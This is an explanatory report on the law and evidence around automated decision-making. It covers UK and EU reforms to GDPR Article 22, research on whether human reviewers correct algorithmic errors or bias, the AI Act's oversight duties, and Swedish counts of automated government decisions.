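Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts must take it into account where it is relevant. For now, British organisations have only the new law and a draft interpretation of it, with no case law.

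### The EU's attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus. The current article gives people a right "not to be subject to" fully automated significant decisions and lists the exceptions. Under the Commission's version, printed in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a significant decision instead "may be based solely on automated processing", but "only where" it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

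"Forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" mean the same when the list of conditions is the same. The Commission's wording would even settle one dispute in favour of the strict reading. It omits any mention of a right that people might have to claim, so a bank could no longer argue that it may automate decisions until somebody objects. The Commission also kept the paragraphs on human intervention and sensitive data.

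The proposal would change the law by making the contract exception apply even if a human could have taken the decision. The accompanying recital says that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the less intrusive one, so the organisation would compare those methods only with each other, not with a human decision. A bank would probably have to show only that it needs a credit decision before lending, which is easy, and would not have to justify automating it.

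The Commission called this a clarification. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected in *Beyond Simplification* (2026) that the proposal replaces a prohibition with a conditional permission and widens the test of necessity. The second objection seems stronger to me.

 It would change which decisions are lawful, whereas the new sentence structure mostly changes the tone.

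Governments were unenthusiastic about the Commission's change at first. In February 2026 the Council, where they negotiate, discussed a compromise text that appeared to drop it, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. But the change returned in April in the reworked form described earlier.

The Council's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), combines the ban with the looser contract exception. The article again gives people a right "unless" an exception applies, but the recital keeps the Commission's reading of "necessary". A lender would therefore get most of what the Commission offered, even though the wording of the article sounds much more protective.

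How much the lender could rely on this depends partly on where the sentence ends up. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours reform, criticises the Council for moving much of the package into recitals and regulators' guidance. Recitals can guide a court's interpretation, but unlike articles they do not bind it. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, also calls the Council's retreat on the package a step in entirely the wrong direction.

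The governments also lacked evidence. In a June 2026 note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, the Council's presidency acknowledged that the proposal had been harder to examine because it had no impact assessment, and that many delegations had raised this. The case for relaxing Article 22 rests on savings in time and money, so an estimate of those savings would have been useful.

*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October and settled the Council's position two weeks later. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

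The European Parliament had not adopted a position by early December, and Rudl expects one in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Rijo reports that the campaign group noyb rates 248 of those from the centre-right European People's Party as weakening privacy. The committee draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions, but it may therefore still change a good deal.

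### Objections and replies

Critics' main objection is that allowing automation moves the burden to the affected person. Under a ban, the organisation has to justify automation before it starts, whereas the British rules leave Ana to notice the decision, suspect a mistake and find the time to dispute it. While the bill was in Parliament, critics also complained that it did too little to clarify the safeguards people would now depend on.

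Supporters can reply that the EU's contract exception already works this way. They can also point to the duty to inform, since people would need much less initiative to use their rights if every refusal letter gave a specific reason and a telephone number. This is a good reply if organisations write such letters, but the companies in the Austrian cases had a similar duty and neglected it.

A review afterwards may also come too late. A week's delay is a nuisance for Ana, but a driver whose account is blocked loses a week's income, and a family whose benefit stops may miss the rent. Uber's defence that drivers could dispute their suspensions would be much stronger under Articles 22A to 22D than it was in the Netherlands, because under those articles the lack of prior review is not in itself a breach. Supporters could answer the objection about delay by requiring quick reviews or by continuing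 payments until the review is over. The British minister can set time limits, but the Act contains none.

Critics also expect firms to add token human reviewers. Article 22C applies only to fully automated decisions, so a firm that passes off a nominal review as meaningful involvement avoids all four safeguards. The definition in Article 22A is meant to prevent this, but outsiders can rarely see how long a reviewer spent on a file.

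Supporters have a fairly strong reply on this point. In the EU, a token human can help a company avoid the ban as well as the safeguards, so a company there has more to gain from pretending that a person decides than one in Britain does. A British lender that automates openly has to give explanations and run a review desk, but may find that cheaper than paying staff to rubber-stamp every decision. The reply doesn't work for sensitive data, where the British ban remains, and it would fail altogether if a minister defined meaningful involvement too loosely.

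### The same refusal in Dublin and Manchester

Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* says the British changes and looser rules on reusing data are together the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. The difference is smaller than this suggests for an ordinary online loan. Suppose Ana applies to one bank in Dublin and another in Manchester, and each bank's software refuses her within seconds because it used her old salary.

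| | Dublin, current law | Dublin, under the Council's May draft | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank needs in order to automate | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | The same | An ordinary legal basis for using her data |
| Whether it matters that a loan officer could decide | Possibly, depending on how courts read "necessary" | No, according to the recital | No |
| Whether Ana can get a human review | Yes, on request | Yes, on request | Yes, on request |
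| What the bank needs if it also uses health data | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | The same | Explicit consent to all the data used, or contract or legal authority plus a substantial public interest |

If both banks do their job properly, Ana's experience is much the same at each. She receives a refusal and an explanation, calls the bank, and an officer corrects her salary figure.

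If the Irish authority investigates the Dublin bank, it can ask which exception covers the bank's automated decisions. If none does, every significant decision the bank automated was unlawful, including the approvals. The ICO would ask the Manchester bank whether it informs people and reviews their cases properly. If the bank doesn't, it has broken Article 22C, but it can fix its safeguards and keep automating.

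The two countries could also differ if the banks buy their scores from an agency. In Dublin, the SCHUFA judgment can make the agency responsible too. British courts may take that judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because it dates from after Brexit. The duty to consider profiling makes it harder for the Manchester bank to claim that a human made the decision if its officer always follows the score, but it does not settle whether Ana can also demand a human review from the agency.

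## The view that a human reviewer adds little protection

Some researchers doubt that human review helps much. They think people who check a computer's output tend to accept it too readily or overrule it in the wrong cases, and that the organisation benefits more from having a reviewer than the applicant does. The argument over Article 22 is largely about whether a person should review a case before the decision or after a complaint, and both sides assume that review helps.

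### Green's two objections

Ben Green gives the best-known version of this view in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions by software alone, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and others require that officials' involvement be meaningful.

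Policies that require human oversight work only if people can oversee algorithms well, and Green's first objection is that the evidence suggests they can't. Green and Kak (2021), in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, also point out that these algorithms were supposed to make up for human deficiencies, yet humans now have to watch over them. If a bank bought scoring software because its loan officers were inconsistent, it is not obvious why the same officers would be good at spotting the software's mistakes.

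His second objection is that a human reviewer makes it easier to adopt a poor system and harder to hold anyone responsible for it. In the Loomis case of 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they kept their discretion. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after face recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The criticism may have been fair, but it drew attention away from the decision to use the software.

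Suppose Ana complains about the officer who confirmed two hundred prepared refusals in a morning. The bank can say that a loan officer decided, and the officer can say that he followed the software. The software company can say that it only made a recommendation, which was also SCHUFA's defence against OQ. Green wrote about governments, but the mass sign-off of health insurance denials suggests that much of his argument applies to companies too.

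### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output too readily, is an old phenomenon that psychologists have documented well in aviation. According to the overview *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Skitka and colleagues found in 1999 that people performing flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

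*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that psychologists treat automation bias mainly as a problem of attention. The likely causes include tiredness, a heavy workload, poor training, the screen layout and whether the reviewer has to answer for the outcome. Even a conscientious loan officer can therefore develop the bias during a morning's work.

People also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is demonstrably more accurate. There is no particular reason to expect this to cancel out the opposite tendency to trust algorithms too much.

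Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing 100 applicants and is wrong about 10 of them. An officer who accepts every recommendation corrects none of the mistakes. A second officer dislikes the software and overrules it in 20 cases, chosen roughly at random. On average he approves two of the 10 applicants the software was wrong about and 18 who should have been refused, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 10 to 26. He would probably pass a legal test of meaningful involvement more easily than the first officer. Frequent overrides show that a reviewer is independent of the software, but whether he protects anyone depends on which recommendations he overrules.

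Older studies found that people make two kinds of mistake: disregarding an algorithm's advice and following it when it is wrong. Stevenson reported in 2018 that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. In a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), participants who received algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. In 2020, researchers found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

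A much-cited experiment by Green and Chen, also from 2019, asked participants to assess defendants before trial with or without a risk score. Later summaries disagree about whether the score made participants more accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports no improvement, and a wider racial disparity in some conditions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that algorithmic advice made participants more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone.

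### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment much closer to Ana's case. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the experiment tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI.

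The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for performance at work. Each also received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to send back to the lender. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant would work and how much they would repay.

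They used these data to train two types of model for hiring and two for lending. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The generic lending model was more accurate than the fair one (91.7% against 84.5%), although the researchers did not test either on a separate set of applicants.

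In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had the fair AI's advice and 477 had the generic AI's. The researchers warned the generic AI's group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how the AI had graded each characteristic, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

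The professionals largely ignored the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

Although the professionals paid the AI little attention, its bias still affected their choices, and they followed the discriminatory "generic" AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women and against Italians. The 477 people in the generic AI group made 5,724 choices, and a slight push in the same direction can shift the average of thousands of choices even if each person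 mostly decides independently.

The professionals' own preferences also mattered, as much with an AI as without one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the longer report by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), concludes that human and algorithmic biases can intersect rather than cancel each other out.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a reviewer will correct a system's bias, but much weaker evidence about cases like Ana's. The professionals saw only the characteristics the models used and could not telephone an applicant or ask for a payslip, so they had no chance to notice a circumstance that the data omitted.

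### Overriding the wrong cases

Correcting a system also takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions while extracting figures on greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. They were less likely to correct the AI when a correction required extra work. Their attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than their demographic characteristics did. The correct figure was usually in the report, so the task was easier than judging whether an applicant will repay a loan. A bank should expect the same problem if its officers can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a page to overturn it.

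Reviewers may intervene least where they would be most useful. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. The paper adds that a decision that weighs several criteria against each other may have no single correct answer. The experiment therefore measured whether different scores led experts to different decisions about the same applicant, which doesn't require knowing who deserved a place.

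Judges have at least shown that professionals will overrule a computer. *Man and machine* reports that in one experiment, judges who saw the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for pretrial release decisions, followed them 70% of the time. Other recent studies have also found frequent overrides.

But it matters when judges override algorithmic advice on sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether judges departed from it. A judge could have a legitimate reason to consider a defendant's job, but it is harder to think of one for considering race, and the departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

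The evidence from actual courtrooms is also weak. Viljoen and colleagues reviewed 22 observational studies, rated more than half at serious risk of bias, and judged the overall strength of the evidence to be low. Human review often fails in experiments, but researchers know less about how often it fails in practice.

### Reviewers who did correct errors

The most encouraging example, which Green himself cites, comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Child welfare staff there see a risk score for each report of possible neglect or abuse and decide which reports to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that when a technical fault produced wrong scores for some children, staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. Staff overrode many of the errors, but not all.

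*Man and machine* also describes a 2025 study that found that some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. When researchers gave a learned model additional information, it predicted these judges' decisions better and the underperforming judges' decisions worse. The good judges apparently used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, while the others overrode it for less useful reasons.

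The information a reviewer has therefore looks like the most important condition. The Allegheny staff could compare the score with the report itself, whereas the Joint Research Centre's participants had only a table of characteristics. Ana's officer could help her because her file showed that she had changed jobs. He could not have found the mistake if the bank had given him only the score and the old salary.

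A reviewer also needs time, ideally an afternoon and at least a good part of an hour. Green told the *Financial Times* that people who oversee algorithms are "on a tight schedule", according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). He also doubted whether they are good at the judgements involved. Extra time may not help someone who doesn't know what to look for, and several participants in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

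Authority depends partly on formal powers, since an officer who cannot approve a loan cannot correct a refusal. But employees who have the power may not use it. The professionals in those interviews saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. The interviews covered only 13 people, all volunteers, so they may not be typical. The Allegheny staff did use their power, despite the extra step.

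The incentives are harder to get right. If a loan officer overrules the software and the borrower defaults, the bank finds out and can trace the loss to him. If he confirms a wrong refusal, the bank will probably never find out, because the applicant never gets a loan to repay. An officer who wants to advance therefore learns to confirm refusals. Paying people for good decisions doesn't solve this on its own. The Joint Research Centre paid professionals this way, and they still earned no more with an AI's help than without it. They got no feedback on their choices, so they couldn't learn whether the AI was more accurate than they were.

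### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to secure some of these conditions. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes it as a product safety law with a concern for individual rights. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. Software that only carries out rules written by people generally doesn't count as AI under the Act, so the Danish tool that added up working hours would probably fall outside it.

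Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as Ana's bank, to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

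Article 14 also explicitly names automation bias. The provider must enable the people who oversee its system to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision in EU law to explicitly name a cognitive bias, but they are not very impressed with how it deals with the problem.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong company, or at least on only one of two. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bank decides how many files its officer gets. A provider might add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual and do nothing more, while the bank keeps giving its officer two hundred files a morning. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that such a warning is not enough because Article 14 demands effective oversight. They also read Article 26 as making deployers responsible for the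 causes they control. Both readings are plausible, but neither is explicit in the text.

A breach would also be hard to prove. One mistaken decision doesn't show that the officer suffered from automation bias, since he may have thought carefully and still got it wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts examine working conditions and the times recorded for each decision. If the log shows 200 confirmations in three hours, the officer spent an average of 54 seconds on each.

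Even then, people may disagree about what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is unfair by the provider's standard, but the employer's reviewer might look at the candidates and disagree. Neither the provider's percentage nor the reviewer's opinion determines whether the result is legally discriminatory.

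Article 14 does not mention algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier think the legislators may have preferred people who wrongly reject an AI's advice to people who wrongly accept it, because the first mistake at least leaves a human in charge. That preference is defensible, but it can harm the person affected by the decision. If a system correctly recommends a loan for Ana and an officer turns her down because he distrusts computers, she is wrongly refused the loan even though a human made the decision.

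Some providers can avoid Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. A system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a person may rely too heavily even on a system meant only for support, and that Article 14 would be useful in such cases.

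### Why compliance does not settle the GDPR question

A bank that supervises its AI system as the AI Act requires may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the two laws apply side by side and have different tests. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover how the system is designed and who is chosen to oversee it. Under the SCHUFA judgment, whether Article 22 applies depends on how strongly the final decision draws on the automated result.

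Suppose a bank buys a system with a clear override button, trains its officers and warns them about automation bias. The officers still refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, without considering anything but the score. The bank may well have met its duties under the AI Act, but its refusals could still be solely automated decisions under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier reach the same conclusion in general terms.

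A provider can also breach Article 14 of the AI Act while the decisions remain human ones. For example, an officer may ignore a badly designed system and consider each application from scratch. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that the final version might be ready by the end of the year.

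### When the duties for high-risk systems apply

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. On the same day as its proposal to reword Article 22, the Commission proposed separate amendments to the AI Act, which went through much faster. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) identifies the resulting law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original August date.

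The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) sets these dates for Articles 14 and 26:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas such as credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
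| Other older systems | Only once their design changes significantly |

A system counts as older if it was on the market or in use before the relevant date. A credit scoring system that a bank starts using in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 until someone significantly changes its design. Banks regularly refit these systems to new data, and how long the exemption lasts may depend largely on whether refitting counts as a significant design change.

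Legislators postponed the duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). The compromise also relaxed a more general duty on training. Organisations would have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but would no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. That seems unfortunate if trained reviewers are supposed to be the safeguard.

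### Improving the review

Many people who accept the evidence against human review conclude that it should be improved. If officers fail because they are rushed and badly informed, the bank can give them more time and better information. The Joint Research Centre's own team takes this view in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which recommends guidance on when to override the system, data for decision-makers about their own performance and possible biases, and continuous monitoring of results.

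Better information sometimes helps reviewers. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found, in an experiment on parole decisions, that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions. But *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which people were more willing to accept a model's advice when it came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was correct. A well-written reason for refusing Ana could make her officer less likely to check her salary.

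A bank could also direct its officers to the cases where the software is unsure. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives an applicant a probability *p* of defaulting, the entropy is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This measure of uncertainty is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it puts the chance of default at 50%. A bank that set its threshold at 0.9 would single out applicants with a predicted risk between about 32% and 68%. For these applicants, it could either hide the prediction, so that the officer decides unaided, or show it with a yellow warning flag.

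Both options would affect some groups more than others. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups with little lending history in the data, so their members would more often fall in the uncertain range. If the bank hides the prediction, these applicants wait longer and depend more on the habits of a particular officer. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that the warning flag is the safer choice under British equality law, but they do not know whether it leads to better decisions. The method also wouldn't have found Ana's problem, because a model can make a high-confidence prediction from the wrong salary.

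The best argument for keeping a human reviewer is that a person can notice something the data omit. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre also thought their strength was assessing a candidate's particular situation. But a loan officer who says "I looked at the whole person" may have discovered that the applicant has a new job, or may simply prefer applicants like himself. A bank can tell these cases apart more easily if officers must record a reason for each override and somebody checks those reasons for patterns.

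Another defence of human review doesn't depend on accuracy. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside non-discrimination. A person who loses a benefit may reasonably want another person to listen and to answer for the decision, even if the outcome stays the same. But an official who confirms a list of refusals without reading the cases provides neither accountability nor empathy.

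### Green's remedy

Green would make institutional oversight the central safeguard, because he does not think better training or clearer screens will fix most human oversight policies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

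A benefits office could produce that evidence fairly cheaply. It might give its staff 500 old cases, including 50 in which the software's recommendation is known to be wrong, and count how many errors they catch and how many sound recommendations they overturn. The staff would have to work at their normal pace and preferably not know which cases were part of the test. If they catch only five errors, the office should stop describing its staff as a safeguard. If they catch 40 and overturn only a few of the 450 sound recommendations, the objection to human review is much weaker in that office.

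Green's proposal addresses the demand for better review, since it allows human reviewers if the agency first shows that they are effective. His opponents want much the same thing, but they would usually keep the reviewer in place while they look for improvements. The difference matters considerably to a claimant whose benefit depends on the system in the meantime.

The remedy fits private companies less well, since no elected body approves a bank's scoring software. A regulator could demand the same evidence but would need staff who can judge it. Public approval could also become a formality if councillors receive a long technical file the evening before the vote.

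Testing in advance also cannot entirely replace individual review. Even if a bank's software decided 99% of 10,000 trial applications correctly, 100 people would still get the wrong decision. Ana could be one of them. To correct her case, the bank needs someone who can learn about her new salary, believe it and change the result.

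## How many government decisions are made without an official

The most complete count comes from Sweden. In 2019, 13 central government agencies made 148 million decisions about private individuals and companies, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). Of these, 137 million went through processes in which software can make the decision, and 121 million (82% of the total) were fully automated. No agency used AI to make any of the decisions.

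Sweden had a little over ten million inhabitants, so the agencies made about 14 decisions per resident that year. Most of them must have been routine. The total also includes decisions about companies, which Article 22 doesn't protect because the GDPR covers only people. The 121 million is therefore not the number of decisions that need an exception from the ban. It is even less a measure of breaches, because Sweden has had a general law authorising automation since 2018.

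### What the Swedish auditors counted

Nobody in Sweden had kept a list of automated decisions, so the audit office, Riksrevisionen, had to make one. Its full Swedish report, *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), describes the method. The auditors picked about 70 agencies that handle many cases, searched their annual reports, websites and budget documents, and asked 20 of them whether they automated decisions. Fourteen did, and all of those except the National Archives answered the survey.

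The result is a good estimate. Agencies don't normally add up all their decisions, so they estimated the totals. The auditors also accept that they may have missed some agencies. One of the 13 agencies only prepares university admissions, which the universities then formally adopt. The count excludes municipalities. By the end of 2019, 17 of them had automated the processing of social assistance with software that gathers the data and proposes a decision.

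The auditors called a decision fully automated if an IT system made it without an official looking at the case. Suppose Ana has moved to Sweden and applies online for parental benefit, which is paid to parents who stay home from work with a child. The Social Insurance Agency's system checks her income, whether she belongs to the Swedish insurance scheme, whether she is entitled to benefit for this child and whether another benefit already covers the same period. If she passes every check, the system approves the claim without an official seeing it.

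But Ana has only just arrived, and the system can't determine whether she is insured, so it refers her claim to an official. The official can decide the whole case, or he can settle only the insurance question and return the claim to the system, which runs its checks again and issues the decision. In the second case, a person has looked at Ana's file, but perhaps only at the question the system couldn't answer. The 16 million decisions that went through automated processes but weren't fully automated presumably involved an official in one of these two ways.

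Software alone took 88% of the decisions in the automated processes. The average share across the agencies' 112 automated processes was only 69%, because some automate every decision and several automate fewer than a fifth. Riksrevisionen infers from the 69% that officials decide just under a third of all cases, but its own totals suggest about 12%. The average apparently gives a small process the same weight as one with millions of decisions, so it describes a typical process rather than the share of all cases decided by software.

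The Social Insurance Agency, the Tax Agency and the Transport Agency made about 97 million fully automated decisions, 80% of all such decisions. The auditors studied one type of decision at each agency.

| Decision, 2019 | Total | Share fully automated | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final income tax for private individuals | 6.7 million | 89.7% | 6.0 million |
| Parental benefit | 3.3 million | 56% | 1.8 million |
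| Learner's permits for drivers | 353,000 | 56% | 200,000 |

(The tax percentage also covers sole traders, so the number in the last column is slightly rough.)

These three types account for about eight million of the 121 million decisions, or 7%. The same agencies made roughly 89 million more in 43 other processes that the auditors did not study closely. The findings below on refusals and errors therefore cover a small, though important, part of the total.

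Swedish agencies have been automating decisions since the 1970s, when the Transport Agency automated four processes. Three other agencies automated one each in the 1980s, and agencies automated six more in the 1990s, 50 in the 2000s and 47 in the 2010s. The oldest processes generally handle the most decisions, so most automated decisions may well come from processes that predate the current interest in AI by decades.

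All 13 agencies used rule-based systems to make decisions. Three also used AI as part of an automated process, to pick out cases for staff or to sort incoming information. The Tax Agency, for example, used it to classify the free-text comments people add to their tax returns and send each one to an official with the right expertise. One agency used profiling to make decisions and to choose cases for checks.

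### Approvals and refusals

The 121 million figure is not broken down into approvals and refusals, but the individual processes give some idea of the split. The parental benefit system only approves claims in full and passes all others to an official to decide. All 1.8 million of its automatic decisions in 2019 were therefore approvals, and officials made any refusals.

The learner's permit system also refers applications to staff readily. It compares each application with the road traffic register and the police registers of crimes and suspects, and refers it if there is the slightest discrepancy or if the applicant has one of certain medical diagnoses. An applicant with nothing on record gets a permit on the day the last document arrives.

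Income tax doesn't fit the distinction well, because a tax assessment sets an amount. Someone who declares a salary and accepts the figures their employer reported gets an automatic decision that they owe tax, which is a burden but an expected one. The system passes a return to an official if it finds an error, the taxpayer has added a comment, or the return matches one of the agency's risk criteria.

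This arrangement resembles that of a cautious bank that lets its software approve loans but not refuse them. In these two application processes, officials were therefore involved in most decisions to turn people down, the group that Article 22 is mainly meant to protect. Automated approvals can still cause problems later, because an agency that pays too much may demand the money back.

### Newer Swedish figures

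Parental benefit has become much more automated since the audit. The share of applications decided without an official rose from 28% in 2014 to 56% in 2019 and is now about 74%, according to *En verksamhet och en ekonomi i balans* (2026), a report the Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) sent to the government in March. A software update in March 2025 accounts for the latest rise. The agency says it has no fixed definition of its "degree of automation", so comparisons over time are approximate.

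The same report goes through the agency's other benefits one by one:

| Type of case | What the share refers to | Handled entirely by software |
|---|---|---|
| Support during labour market programmes | Cases | About 70% |
| Personal assistance for disabled people | Decisions on entitlement | None |
| Personal assistance for disabled people | Payments | About 50% |
| Housing allowance | Applications | None |
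| Housing allowance | Final reconciliation | About 90% |
| Child benefit | Cases that drop out of automatic payment | About 30% |
| Reconsideration of any benefit | Requests | None |

Child benefit has the lowest percentage above zero, at 30%, but is probably among the most automated benefits in the table. The agency pays the great majority of it automatically, and the 30% applies only to the cases that drop out of that routine. For housing allowance, the automated share is zero for applications and 90% for final reconciliations.

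Officials generally handle claims that depend on a person's disability or capacity to work. Besides personal assistance, the agency manually handles work injury annuities, care allowance for disabled children and activity compensation for young adults with reduced capacity to work. Once an official has decided that a person is entitled to a benefit, software makes most of the payments and recalculations.

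Recalculation can leave a family owing money. Sweden, for example, pays housing allowance provisionally and later compares it with the household's actual income. An official approved the family's application, but software probably worked out the debt, so a count of automated decisions that covered only applications would miss it.

Automation may not expand much soon. Försäkringskassan writes that old IT systems limit further automation and that it has already automated the benefits with the largest volumes. Sweden's social insurance inspectorate reached a similar conclusion this year. According to Försäkringskassan's summary of the inspectorate's report, agencies could automate more steps, but the way the benefit rules are written, the shortage of reliable digital information and the old systems hinder this. The inspectorate warned that politicians may expect more than the agencies can deliver.

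### What the auditors criticised

The audit was fairly positive about the service people receive. Decisions came faster, at no higher administrative cost. Its main criticism was that the agencies seldom checked whether their automated decisions were correct.

All three agencies tested their software thoroughly and watched for unusual numbers of cases, which is a good way to find crashes and programming mistakes. But software that works perfectly will still approve a wrong claim if the applicant gave false information and no register contradicts it. The Social Insurance Agency had known for years that some parents received benefit for days when they worked. In 2016 it checked 1,000 random parental benefit cases and found errors in 10% of them, affecting 2% of the days it had paid for. The sample was not limited to automatic decisions, so it doesn't show whether officials made fewer errors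 than the software.

The agency had planned more checks since it automated the benefit in 2014, but six years later it had not permanently introduced random or risk-based checks. In September 2019 it began examining 10,000 random cases. It was due to finish the following April but had not done so by October 2020. Meanwhile, it removed automatic decisions from its regular internal checks so that these could focus on mistakes by staff. It planned targeted checks of the automatic decisions instead, but those had not started by October 2020 either.

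The Tax Agency selected risky returns for officials to examine. Riksrevisionen found that the agency examined too few, given how many deductions people claimed and how many of those were wrong. It also found that officials skipped some of the checks the system assigned to them. The exact figures are secret. The agency also measured errors in a random sample of decided returns, but left out returns that taxpayers had approved without changes, which software always decides.

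The Transport Agency stopped spot checks of fully automated learner's permits in 2018 because they had never found an error. That is a reasonable argument for stopping them in a process that refers every discrepancy to staff. Staff at all three agencies also reported no programming errors in the processes the auditors studied, but this is less reassuring because none of the agencies was then checking all its automatic decisions after they were made.

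Agencies do find errors in other ways. Of the 13 agencies, 12 had discovered wrong decisions in their automated processes. Most had found some through their own checks, and nearly as many had learned of some because a member of the public got in touch or an official noticed a problem. The most common cause was an honest mistake by the person concerned. Complaints are a poor way to find errors in people's favour, because few parents will report that they were paid too much.

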